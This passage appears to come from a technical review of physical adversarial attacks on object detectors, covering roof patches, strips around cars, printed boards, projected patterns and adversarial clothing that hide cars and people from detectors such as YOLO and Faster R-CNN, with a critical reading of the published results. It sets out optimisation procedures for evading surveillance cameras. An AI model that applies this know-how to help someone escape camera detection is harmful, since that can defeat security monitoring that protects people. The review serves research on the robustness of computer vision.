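In edited images of the street, the strips were more effective, lowering the cars' objectness scores by 81% on average compared with 71% for the roof patch. On real cars the order reversed. The table shows the average objectness with the printed patch divided by the average without it, for parked cars in sunlight, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

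| Car | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.748 |

If a car's normal score is 0.9, a ratio of 0.429 lowers it to 0.39, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. A ratio of 0.748 lowers it only to 0.67, so the detector would still report the white car. The strips were less effective than the roof patch even though they cover nearly twice the area.

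This comparison rests on two cars in one street, and the roof patch was not reliable either. In the car park, where the cars stood too close together for strips, the white car still had a ratio of 0.746 with the roof patch. Du and colleagues also did not print random patterns as a control. In their edited images of the street, such patterns lowered objectness by 22 to 29%, so part of the physical effect may come simply from covering the roof or changing the ground.

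Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, return to the same question, but only their digital results are new. The physical measurements they present are those of Du and colleagues. They add a version with strips on only two sides of the car and report mAP as well as objectness:

| Placement | Objectness lowered by | mAP | mAP with a random pattern |
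|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 56.22 | – |
| Roof | 72.59% | 5.98 | 20.01 |
| Three strips | 85.51% | 7.46 | 27.28 |
| Two strips | 67.43% | 10.85 | 39.65 |

The three strips lower objectness more than the roof patch does, as Du and colleagues also found, but the roof patch lowers mAP slightly more. Whether patches beside the car are stronger in edited images therefore depends on the measure. So does Woo and Lee's conclusion that simulating rain, snow and fog during training doesn't help. Patches trained with simulated weather lowered objectness less, but they lowered mAP more for all three placements, on both clear and weather-altered test images.

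Woo and Lee attribute the reversal on real cars to alignment. A roof patch stays in the same position relative to the car, while a small error in laying out the strips, or a change in the camera's angle, alters the pattern around the car. The strips are also little more than one pixel wide at 15 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of the aerial photographs used to train the detector, so a slight blur would mix them with the road.

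A larger patch would be less sensitive to blur but harder to lay out and easier to notice. According to Woo and Lee, *Physical Adversarial Background Patch Against Aerial Object Detection Based on Pareto Efficiency* (2025), by Li, Li and colleagues, balances the patch's area against its effect. At the extreme, a texture over the full scene can defeat a certified defence called ObjectSeeker.

Du and colleagues see a practical advantage in patterns on the ground, because the owner can drive the car into place without modifying it. However, the pattern protects the car only while it is parked there.

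## A printed patch that hides a person

Someone who wants to walk past a surveillance camera undetected has to carry the pattern. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) computed a patch to hide people from YOLOv2, printed it about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it in front of their bodies.

### People vary more than stop signs

Stop signs all have the same shape and nearly the same colours, so an attacker can start from one picture of a sign and simulate different views of it. People vary in clothing, skin colour, size and pose, look different from the front and the back, and appear in many more settings. Software can also use a sign's corners to work out exactly where a pattern belongs, but a body has no such fixed points.

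Thys and colleagues therefore used photographs of many different people, taken from the INRIA Person dataset, which mostly contains full-length pedestrians. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run YOLOv2 on the photographs and save the boxes that it puts around people.
2. Paste the current patch at the centre of each box, with random noise and random changes in size, brightness, contrast and rotation (up to 20 degrees).
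3. Run the detector on the altered photographs and compute a loss from its scores.
4. Use the gradient to change the patch, and repeat.

The detector supplies the boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand. An attacker could use footage from the camera they want to evade. Thys and colleagues expect this to produce a stronger patch for that scene, but they didn't test it.

### Which score to minimise

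The loss has three parts:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{nps}}+\beta L_{\text{tv}}+L_{\text{obj}}$$

The first two terms penalise unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes, much like the penalties used for stop signs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their weights. $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest score among the detector's candidate boxes. The researchers tried three versions of this score: objectness, the probability of "person", and the product of the two.

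They pasted the resulting patches onto test images and measured recall at a confidence threshold of 0.4:

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises the "person" probability | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images served as the correct answers, so its recall on those images is 100% even if it missed some people. With a patch, recall is the share of those detections that remain. Random noise removes 13% of them, probably because it covers part of the body. Minimising objectness removes another 61%, while minimising the class probability removes another 10%.

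Thys and colleagues plot precision against recall for every version but list no precision values. Minimising objectness gave the lowest average precision. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 25.5%.

Lowering the class score tends to replace "person" with another label. One patch that minimised the product of the class and objectness scores resembled a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Such a patch may fail on a detector trained without a teddy-bear class, which is another reason to minimise objectness instead. But relabelling doesn't explain the high recall of the class-only patch, since a person labelled as a teddy bear should count as missed. YOLOv8 and later versions have no objectness score.

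The physical evidence is a video and some still frames. Thys and colleagues say that the printed patch works quite well if the person holds it in the right position, but they give no detection rate, distances or number of frames. They acknowledge that it transfers poorly to Faster R-CNN. The journalist Peng (2019) reported that a website was selling T-shirts with the pattern within a week. David Ha, a researcher at Google, said the print would be useless against any system that didn't run a variant of YOLOv2.

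### Patches that resemble ordinary pictures

A garish board may get someone past a camera but not past a guard. Hu, Kung and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021). They searched for the patch among the pictures that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce. The GAN's generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture, and the attacker adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels. With the highest person score as the loss, the search has the form

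$$z^*=\arg\min_z\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_b\ s_b\big(A(G(z),x,t)\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ pastes the picture onto the people in image $x$ after a random transformation $t$, and $s_b$ is the person score of box $b$. A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, can replace the GAN. In either case the generator excludes most possible patterns, and with them many that would fool the detector more effectively.

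Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, compared the GAN patch with the one by Thys and colleagues. They again treated each detector's clean output as correct, so an unpatched image would score 100. The GAN patch left YOLOv2 with an mAP of 12.06, compared with 5.66 for the older patch. The gap was much wider on YOLOv3, at 34.93 against 13.89, but only three points on Faster R-CNN.

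The loss of strength is more serious in physical tests. *AdvReal* (2025) describes photographs of people whose tops and trousers carried several copies of a patch. The table gives the share of cases in which YOLOv5 failed to detect the person properly:

| Patch and lighting | 2 metres | 3 metres | 4 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, good light | 81% | 35% | 27% |
| GAN patch, good light | 65% | 14% | 0% |
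| Thys and colleagues, poor light | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| GAN patch, poor light | 3% | 0% | 0% |

It is also unclear how much less conspicuous the GAN patch is in return, because neither of the two measurements described here involved a human observer. On an automatic image-quality score, it got 62, slightly below the 67 for the patch by Thys and colleagues, but that score measures visual quality, not whether a passer-by would find the clothes odd. A program built to find adversarial patches detected the GAN patch in 61% of cases and the older one in 65%, although its average confidence was much lower for the GAN patch (0.11 against 0.64). *AdvReal* quotes the 0.11 as a detection rate, which makes the GAN patch seem much harder to find than it was.

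### Transfer to other detectors

Computing a patch on several detectors can improve transfer but takes more memory and time. T-SEA (2023), short for "transfer-based self-ensemble attack", uses a single detector but keeps varying the training images, the patch and the detector itself, so that the patch depends less on features specific to one network.

T-SEA varies the detector with a technique called ShakeDrop, which *AdvReal* also adopts. Many detectors contain residual blocks, which compute a correction $H(x)$ and add it to their input $x$. ShakeDrop changes the size of that correction at random:

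$$x_{\text{out}}=x+(\gamma+\omega-\gamma\omega)\,H(x)$$

Here $\gamma$ is randomly 0 or 1, and $\omega$ is a random number from a range centred on 1. If $\gamma=1$, the factor in brackets is 1 and the block works normally. If $\gamma=0$, the factor is $\omega$, so an $\omega$ of 0.7 shrinks the correction by 30%. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly different network at each step, despite having only one set of weights.

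AdvReal's main addition is training on flat and three-dimensional images together. For the flat images, the software pastes the patch onto photographs of people, as Thys and colleagues did. For the three-dimensional images, it puts the patch on the clothes of a computer-generated person, simulates folds in the fabric and places the figure in a street photograph. It scales the figure to suit its distance from the camera and matches its brightness and contrast to the background. The loss is the sum of the detection scores from both kinds of image and a smoothness penalty.

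The team computed a patch on YOLOv2 and tested it on that detector and seven others, using computer-generated people. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent:

| Detector | Random noise | Thys and colleagues | GAN patch | T-SEA | AdvReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 6.1 | 61.9 | 89.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 38.1 | 77.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 5.2 | 51.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 74.5 |
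| YOLOv8 | 10.4 | 42.6 | 10.4 | 39.4 | 67.3 |
| YOLOv11 | 4.6 | 22.5 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 67.5 |
| YOLOv12 | 5.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 21.7 | 70.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 32.3 | 51.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 3.7 | 30.3 | 13.2 | 51.5 | 59.1 |

AdvReal has the highest success rate on every detector, and it averages 66.8% on the seven it wasn't computed on, compared with 36.7% for T-SEA. But the test used the same kind of computer-generated human figure that AdvReal was trained on, while T-SEA and the patch by Thys and colleagues were designed to be pasted flat. The paper also reports inconsistent results for the competing methods. T-SEA's success rate on YOLOv2 is 61.9% in this test and 38.1% in another table with the same IoU threshold.

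An attack could count as a success in these tests even if the detector still found the person. The team counted an attack as successful if the detector's box had an IoU below 0.5 with the true one, or a confidence below 0.5. They also varied the IoU limit for patches computed and tested on the same detector. On Faster R-CNN, AdvReal succeeded in 99.6% of cases at a limit of 0.5 but in only 6.7% at a limit of 0.1. In the other 93%, the detector still reported a person with a box that overlapped the real one, and a surveillance system would probably still have raised an alarm. On YOLOv2, the same change lowered the rate from 86.8% to 45.0%, so the patch hid people far more often on that detector.

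The abstract of *AdvReal* gives the 70.1% on YOLOv12 as a physical result, but it comes from the computer-generated images. For the physical tests by distance, the team printed 14 copies of each patch on a long-sleeved top and trousers and ran the photographs through YOLOv5:

| Patch | Good light, at 2 / 3 / 4 metres | Poor light, at 2 / 3 / 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 84% / 94% / 81% | 90% / 95% / 98% |
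| AdvReal, computed on YOLOv2 | 81% / 93% / 97% | 94% / 94% / 34% |
| AdvReal, computed on YOLOv5 | 84% / 95% / 97% | 100% / 100% / 91% |
| AdvReal, computed on Faster R-CNN | 100% / 100% / 92% | 95% / 100% / 100% |

Here AdvReal's large lead over T-SEA disappears. T-SEA averages 90% over the six conditions, compared with 82% for the AdvReal patch computed on YOLOv2 and 98% for the one computed on Faster R-CNN. The tables include no ordinary clothing as a control, but the GAN patch's near-zero success in poor light suggests that darkness alone rarely hid anyone. In separate videos of people turning on the spot, AdvReal worked best from the front and back, where more of the pattern is visible.

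Yan and colleagues try a different approach with their method, TriPatch. They argue that a patch that lowers only the confidence scores leaves the detector's other stages free to compensate. Their loss therefore has one term for the average person score and one for how well confident boxes fit the real person. A third term is meant to disrupt NMS:

$$L_{\text{nms}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\ne j}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\mathrm{IoU}(b_i,b_j)-0.5}\big)\,c_i\,c_j\Big]$$

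The mean covers pairs of the most confident boxes, $c_i$ is the confidence of box $b_i$, and 0.5 is the usual NMS limit. Yan and colleagues say that this term makes the boxes more likely to delete one another. Minimising the term should have the opposite effect, because doing so reduces the overlap between boxes.

The term can still help the attack by lowering the confidence scores. If two boxes have an IoU of 0.8, moving them completely apart reduces the penalty by 45%, but halving both confidences reduces it by 75%. The term therefore probably acts as a second confidence loss. According to the paper, removing any of the three terms weakens the attack.

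TriPatch lowers mAP more than T-SEA on all eight detectors tested, by 1 to 5 points. On YOLOv8, mAP is 7.42 with TriPatch and 12.35 with T-SEA, and on Faster R-CNN it is 28.40 and 31.16. TriPatch's scores match those for patches computed on the detector under attack, although the stated threat model gives the attacker no access to it. The comparison therefore doesn't measure transfer, despite the paper's title.

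A separate table covers transfer, but its header and the accompanying text give different axes for the attacked detector. If the header is right, a patch computed on YOLOv2 reduces YOLOv4 to 0.08, while YOLOv4's own patch leaves it at 18.87, which is hard to believe. If the text is right, the YOLOv2 patch leaves YOLOv5 at 4.99, YOLOv8 at 12.35, YOLOv4 at 37.16 and Faster R-CNN at 44.25. The second reading is more plausible and fits the usual pattern of weaker transfer to two-stage detectors.

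For the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. Yan and colleagues made 20 attempts at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (straight ahead and 30 degrees to either side). They report high success when the volunteers faced the camera and "acceptable" success from the sides, but give no percentages in the text. They call 1.5 metres a far-range surveillance distance, but many security cameras are further than that from the people they film.

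### Attacks that see only output scores

An attacker who can submit images to a detector and read its scores can adapt the patch to that detector directly. MohajerAnsari and colleagues do this with PatchBandit, which searches for the patch's position, pattern and size together. For each image, it tries to suppress whichever class has the highest score, which may be a boat or a bicycle rather than a person.

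In each round, PatchBandit chooses a position from a grid. It describes every position by features such as its distance from the object and the surrounding texture, and estimates how well these features predict a drop in the score. It then draws one plausible version of that estimate at random and picks the position with the largest predicted drop. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries many positions while the estimate is uncertain and concentrates on the best ones later.

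To change the pattern without gradients, PatchBandit adds $M$ random noise patterns $\epsilon_i$ to the patch $\theta$, one at a time, and queries the detector with each result:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\tilde r_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tilde r_i$ is the reduction in the score, rescaled so that the average is zero. The patch moves towards noise that reduced the score more than average and away from noise that reduced it less. If several rounds bring no progress, PatchBandit enlarges the patch.

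An attack succeeds only if it lowers the score of the original class by at least 0.25 and leaves it at 0.10 or less. The figures for area are medians:

| Detector | Success | Patch area, share of image |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 8.3% |

These rates aren't comparable with those for the printed patches above, because PatchBandit computes a new patch for every image and may place it directly over the object. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no test with an unoptimised patch of the same size, so part of the success may come from covering the object. The paper also lists a typical confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is impossible if nine out of ten attacks lowered the score by at least 0.25.

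The paper gives the median number of queries for YOLOv5 as 1,079 in one place and 49 in another. The 49 is probably the number of rounds, since 49 rounds of 22 queries plus one initial query make exactly 1,079. The figures for Faster R-CNN, 177 and 8, fit the same formula. The authors compare the 49 with about 110,000 queries for an earlier score-only attack that searches a GAN, and claim an advantage of more than three orders of magnitude. With 1,079 queries, the advantage is about two orders of magnitude. The GAN attack also produces a universal patch, so it needs only one search for many images.

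Choosing positions by their features made little difference on YOLOv5, where a version that ignored the features succeeded slightly more often (78.9%). On Faster R-CNN, using the features halved the number of queries.

The physical test used one patch, computed in simulation for a bottle, and four photographs taken from 40 to 54 centimetres away. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle as a chair in one photograph and a television in another. When the researchers put the patch on two other bottles, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle both times, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place.

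### From the screen to the street

All these attacks lose some strength when the pattern is printed. Biton, Shams and colleagues measured this loss in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), using five objects, none of them a person. Without a patch, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detected the objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Patches pasted into the image lowered this to 0.66, but the same patches, printed on an industrial machine costing about $35,000, lowered it only to 0.90.

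Colour is part of the cause. The digital and printed versions differed in 99% of their pixels, but that figure counts even a difference of one colour level, and 78% of pixels also changed between photographs of an undisturbed scene taken 30 seconds apart.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh provide better evidence on individual causes in *Breaking the Illusion*. They put a printed patch made with Lee and Kolter's method beside several household objects, varied the conditions and imitated each change digitally. With the patch present, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.40 under a coloured lamp but 0.14 in the closest digital imitation of that light, so the simulation made the patch look far stronger than it was. The printed patch hardly worked under blue to violet light.

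Digital brightening didn't weaken the patch, but in the real scene the patch stopped working once the image was overexposed. Strong blur also removed its effect. Reducing the number of colours in the image did not, so a printer's limited range of colours may matter less than a shift in the colours it does produce. These results suggest that the strength of a patch carried outdoors could change with the time of day and the camera's exposure.

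Biton and colleagues avoid printing altogether. Their method, PAPLA, computes the patch in the physical scene with a projector:

1. Project the current pattern onto the object.
2. Photograph the scene.
3. Use the photograph and an existing attack, such as DPatch, to update the pattern.
4. Project the new pattern and repeat.

The photographs already include the effects of the surface, the lighting and the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate them. The table gives YOLOv3's confidence in each object under DPatch. The last column shows the higher of the scores from a stereo camera's two lenses.

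| Object | Printed patch | PAPLA, one lens | PAPLA, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The gain is large with a single lens. With two lenses, three of the four objects reach a confidence of at least 0.5, which suggests that the projected pattern is sensitive to small changes in viewpoint. The projector also lights up more than the patch. Biton and colleagues compare the scores with those of the unlit object, not with those under a random pattern of the same brightness, so the extra light may account for part of the effect.

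PAPLA's effect also depends on projector brightness, distance and surface colour. In 81 tests on the model car, the strongest projector (6,000 lumens) lowered the detector's confidence by a median of 30%, compared with 7% for the weakest (1,800 lumens). The median reduction rose from less than 1% at half a metre to 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack looks strongest where detection was already about to fail. Pale surfaces worked best. Confidence dropped to zero on white, light grey and yellow cups, but fell by only 45% on a blue one.

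Outdoors, the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to zero for a real parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. The projector needs a clear line of sight to the target and can't adjust the pattern to a moving object, so it can't hide someone walking past a camera.

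## Clothing that evades person detectors

A board held in front of the body stays flat and faces the camera, but a pattern on a shirt folds as the wearer walks and partly disappears from view as they turn. Researchers first simulated wrinkles to account for the folds. They then covered whole garments so the pattern would work from every side, and more recently have optimised it over an entire walk.

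### Simulating wrinkles

Expectation over transformation (EOT) normally resizes, rotates and skews the whole pattern using affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight. If the left end of a strip stays in place and the right end moves by 10 pixels, the midpoint has to move by 5. A fold in a shirt can move the midpoint by 20 pixels and leave both ends where they were.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, therefore added a thin plate spline, a smooth mapping that bends an image so that chosen control points land in given places. A pixel at $p=(x,y)$ shifts horizontally by

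$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U\big(\lVert\hat p_i-p\rVert\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

and a second copy of the formula, with its own coefficients, gives the vertical shift. The first three terms are the affine part. The sum adds the bending, and $c_i$ sets how strongly control point $\hat p_i$ contributes to it. The name refers to a thin metal plate that passes through a set of fixed points and bends as little as possible between them.

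Universal Physical Camouflage also simulated folds, but Xu and colleagues measured them on a real shirt:

1. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it, which gave 40 short videos with 2,003 frames.
2. In each frame, software located the corners of the squares, up to 128 of them.
3. They aligned pairs of frames using four points marked by hand, and matched each corner in one frame to the nearest corner in the other.
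4. They solved a set of linear equations for the spline that moves the first set of corners onto the second. With all 128 corners, there are 131 unknowns in each direction.

The optimisation applies these measured deformations to the pattern, along with the usual changes in size, angle and light. Xu and colleagues replaced the non-printability score with a formula that predicts how each colour will look on cloth. They fitted the formula to 960 colours printed on a shirt and used it during the optimisation to give the detector the predicted print. For YOLOv2, the loss is the highest person score of any box. For Faster R-CNN, the attack pushes every box towards the background class.

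The printed shirts appeared in 24 new videos, in which the wearer walked with one or two people in other clothes. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded. The flat patch is the pattern by Thys and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues recomputed on their own videos and printed on the same kind of shirt. The "new scenes" had locations and people absent from the training videos.

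| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2: indoors / outdoors / new scenes | Faster R-CNN: indoors / outdoors / new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | 19 / 17 / 17 | 15 / 16 / 12 |
| T-shirt method without wrinkles | 39 / 36 / 34 | 27 / 25 / 25 |
| T-shirt method with wrinkles | 64 / 47 / 59 | 50 / 42 / 48 |

Averaged over the three settings, the full method succeeds against YOLOv2 in 57% of frames, compared with 18% for the flat patch. Simulating wrinkles accounts for about half of that gain, and the rest presumably comes from the colour formula and the wider range of simulated changes. Outdoors, simulating wrinkles adds only 11 percentage points.

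Xu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7, so a wearer with a detection score of 0.65 counted as hidden. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees to the side. Its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The success rate was also lower when the wearer sat down (32%) than when they ran in place (63%).

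The pattern barely transferred. In edited images, a pattern computed on one of the two detectors succeeded in only 10 to 13% of frames on the other. Xu and colleagues therefore also computed a pattern for both:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\lVert w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{N}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi_i(\delta)$ is the average loss of pattern $\delta$ on detector $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The full objective also penalises abrupt colour changes. The inner maximisation gives more weight to whichever detector still detects the wearer with the highest confidence, and $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards equality. The pattern succeeded in 60% of frames on YOLOv2 and 32% on Faster R-CNN with equal weights, compared with 53% and 47% with adjustable weights.

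In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2020) studied transfer across a wider range of detectors, datasets and kinds of object. Their clothing also had its pattern on the front, so it did not solve the problem of the wearer turning away from the camera.

### A texture that works in any piece

When a patch is repeated all over a garment, the camera often sees the right half of one copy next to the left half of another. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured how much this weakens the attack. They pasted patterns onto test images and calculated YOLOv2's average precision, treating its detections on the unmodified images as correct. The patch by Thys and colleagues lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.35. Pieces cut at random from a tiled version of the same patch lowered it only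 to 0.83, not far below the 0.96 for random colours.

AdvTexture is meant to evade person detectors with any sufficiently large piece of the texture. The researchers first trained a generator network that turns a grid of random numbers into a texture. The network applies the same filters at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger texture with the same kind of pattern throughout. The training loss combines the average confidence of the detector's boxes with a smoothness penalty and a term that rewards variety.

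In the second stage, they kept the generator fixed and searched for the best input. The generator needs a grid of at least 9 × 9 cells, but they optimised a tile of only 4 × 4 and filled the larger grid by wrapping around the tile's edges:

$$z_{\text{crop}}(u,v)=z_{\text{tile}}\big((i+u)\bmod 4,\ (j+v)\bmod 4\big)$$

If the columns are numbered 0 to 3 and a crop starts at column 2, it contains columns 2, 3, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Joining the opposite edges of a sheet in this way makes a torus, so Hu and colleagues call the technique toroidal cropping. Each step starts from a random cell $(i,j)$, so the search also covers pieces that cross the join between two tiles. The finished tile can repeat across a roll of fabric of any size.

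Random pieces of AdvTexture reduced average precision to 0.36, almost as low as with the complete Thys patch. Without the search for a tile, the score was 0.47. Toroidal cropping without the generator gave 0.66, a slightly weaker attack than ordinary random cropping from a sheet of the same size (0.61). The generator therefore contributes more than the toroidal cropping, although the cropping allows an optimised tile to repeat without a break.

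A tailor sewed the printed fabric into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people wore them and turned slowly in a circle, 2 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors. Hu and colleagues calculated the attack success rate at nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and averaged the results. For example, a wearer whom the detector scores at 0.55 in every frame is detected at five thresholds and missed at four, for a success rate of 44%.

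A T-shirt whose pattern was computed on YOLOv2 had a success rate close to 100% from the front and back, but a lower one from the side, where less of the fabric was visible. Tiled versions of the two older patterns stayed below 50% at almost every angle. The dress had the highest success rate, at 89%, compared with 29% for the skirt. The T-shirt's success rate fell with distance, from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres.

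Hu and colleagues also made clothes with the pattern from Xu's T-shirt, which they copied from the published paper. The pattern evaded detection when the wearer faced the camera but became less effective as they turned. This supports the original finding for front views and confirms that it holds only over a limited range of angles.

The transfer results for AdvTexture are very uneven. The table gives success rates in per cent for printed T-shirts:

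| Texture computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 45.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7 | 23.7 | 93.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7 | 35.9 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.8 |

A shirt designed against YOLOv2 never worked on Faster R-CNN, while one designed against Faster R-CNN worked on YOLOv2 more than half the time. The figure for YOLOv3 against its own texture depends on how large the wearers appear in the frame. YOLOv3 predicts large, medium and small boxes in separate branches, and the texture mainly affected the medium one. Hu and colleagues therefore shrank the video frames by half before running this detector to make the wearers the right size, which someone walking past a camera could not do.

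### Camouflage designed on a 3D body

As with AdvReal, the success rates for AdvTexture depend on the IoU limit, which Hu and colleagues had set at 0.5. In a follow-up, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) varied this limit for Faster R-CNN, using computer-generated people. The table gives success rates in per cent:

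| Pattern | IoU limit 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Thys patch, tiled | 69.3 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 86.0 |
| AdvTexture | 1.4 | 21.7 | 87.1 | 100.0 |
| AdvCaT | 95.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

AdvTexture appears to succeed every time at the usual limit, but the detector still put a confident box on some part of the person in almost every image. The 93% success rate for printed shirts against Faster R-CNN may therefore come largely from badly fitting boxes. The limit mattered less against YOLOv3. In another group's digital test, described below, AdvTexture's success fell only from 82% to 77% when the limit was lowered from 0.5 to 0.01.

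AdvCaT, the new method in the 2023 paper, also tries to make the clothes less conspicuous by imitating camouflage. It uses a few fixed colours and scatters control points for each of them over the garment. A pixel at $x$ is more likely to take colour $i$ if it lies close to that colour's control points $b_{ij}$:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)},\qquad w_i(x)=\sum_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right)$$

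Suppose a green point is 10 pixels away from a pixel and a brown point is 20 pixels away. With $\alpha=10$, the pixel has a 73% probability of being green, and with $\alpha=2$ the probability is 99%, so a small $\alpha$ gives patches with sharp borders. Moving the points changes the shapes of the patches, and the gradient gives the direction to move them. To choose a single colour for each pixel, AdvCaT adds a random number to the logarithm of each colour's probability and picks the colour with the largest result. During optimisation, it uses a smooth approximation of this choice so that gradients can pass through. It also optimises part of these random numbers, which makes the attack stronger but the pattern less like real camouflage.

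The software puts the texture on a three-dimensional figure in a T-shirt and trousers. Unlike a flat patch, a garment is made of pieces that are separate on the sewing pattern but meet when worn, as the front and back of a shirt do at the side seam. Stretching the flat layout can therefore put colours from the back onto a sleeve. Hu and colleagues made a second map of the garment in which pieces that meet on the body also meet on the map. They apply the wrinkles to this map with a thin plate spline and transfer the result back to the sewing pattern. A second spline distorts the body and clothes in three dimensions.

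This simulation made the biggest difference in the physical test. Three actors turned in a circle 3 metres from the camera, and Hu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.5 and an IoU limit of 0.1. Clothes designed with the simulated distortions hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of 192 frames, compared with 19.3% for clothes designed without them. Ordinary random camouflage never hid anyone. The success rate stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres.

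Hu and colleagues tested how natural the clothes look by showing 93 participants pictures of the same T-shirt with eight different patterns. On a scale from 1 ("not natural at all") to 7 ("very natural"), AdvCaT scored 4.89, and two ordinary patterns scored 5.05 and 6.08. The other adversarial patterns scored significantly lower than AdvCaT. These ratings are better evidence than an automatic quality score, but participants only saw pictures of a shirt on a screen. Someone wearing a matching camouflage top and trousers in an office might attract more attention than the score suggests.

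AdvCaT transfers well only to some detectors. In computer-generated images, the pattern for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 92% of cases on Mask R-CNN, 65% on Deformable DETR and 28% on YOLOv3. (The main text gives 23% for YOLOv3, but in the full table that figure belongs to the pattern computed on Deformable DETR.)

Covering more of the body also helps against defended detectors. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a physical success rate of 96.06% for one set of clothes against an undefended Faster R-CNN and more than 64.84% against each of nine defended versions. This work comes from the same laboratory as AdvTexture and AdvCaT, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

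### Staying hidden for a whole walk

A success rate of 86% per frame still leaves many frames in which a detector could raise an alarm. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore optimised a shirt, trousers and hat over a simulated walk. A cloth simulator computes how the garments swing and fold at each moment, with fabrics from light silk to stiff denim. For frame $x_t$, let $L(x_t)$ be the confidence of the box that best fits the wearer. The loss for the walk is

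$$L_{\text{seq}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_tL(x_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{2L(x_t)}}{\sum_k e^{2L(x_k)}}$$

If a walk had only two frames, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first would receive 83% of the weight. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the frames in which the detector is most likely to find the wearer.

Zhou and colleagues printed the outfit and filmed short walks that began 3 metres from a camera mounted 2.5 to 3 metres high. They counted a frame as a success if YOLOv3's confidence was below 0.3 or the box had an IoU below 0.1. The table compares the complete method with versions that leave out one part:

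| Version | Frames hidden | Videos hidden from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Without the sequence weighting | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the cloth simulator | 56.6% | 2.1% |

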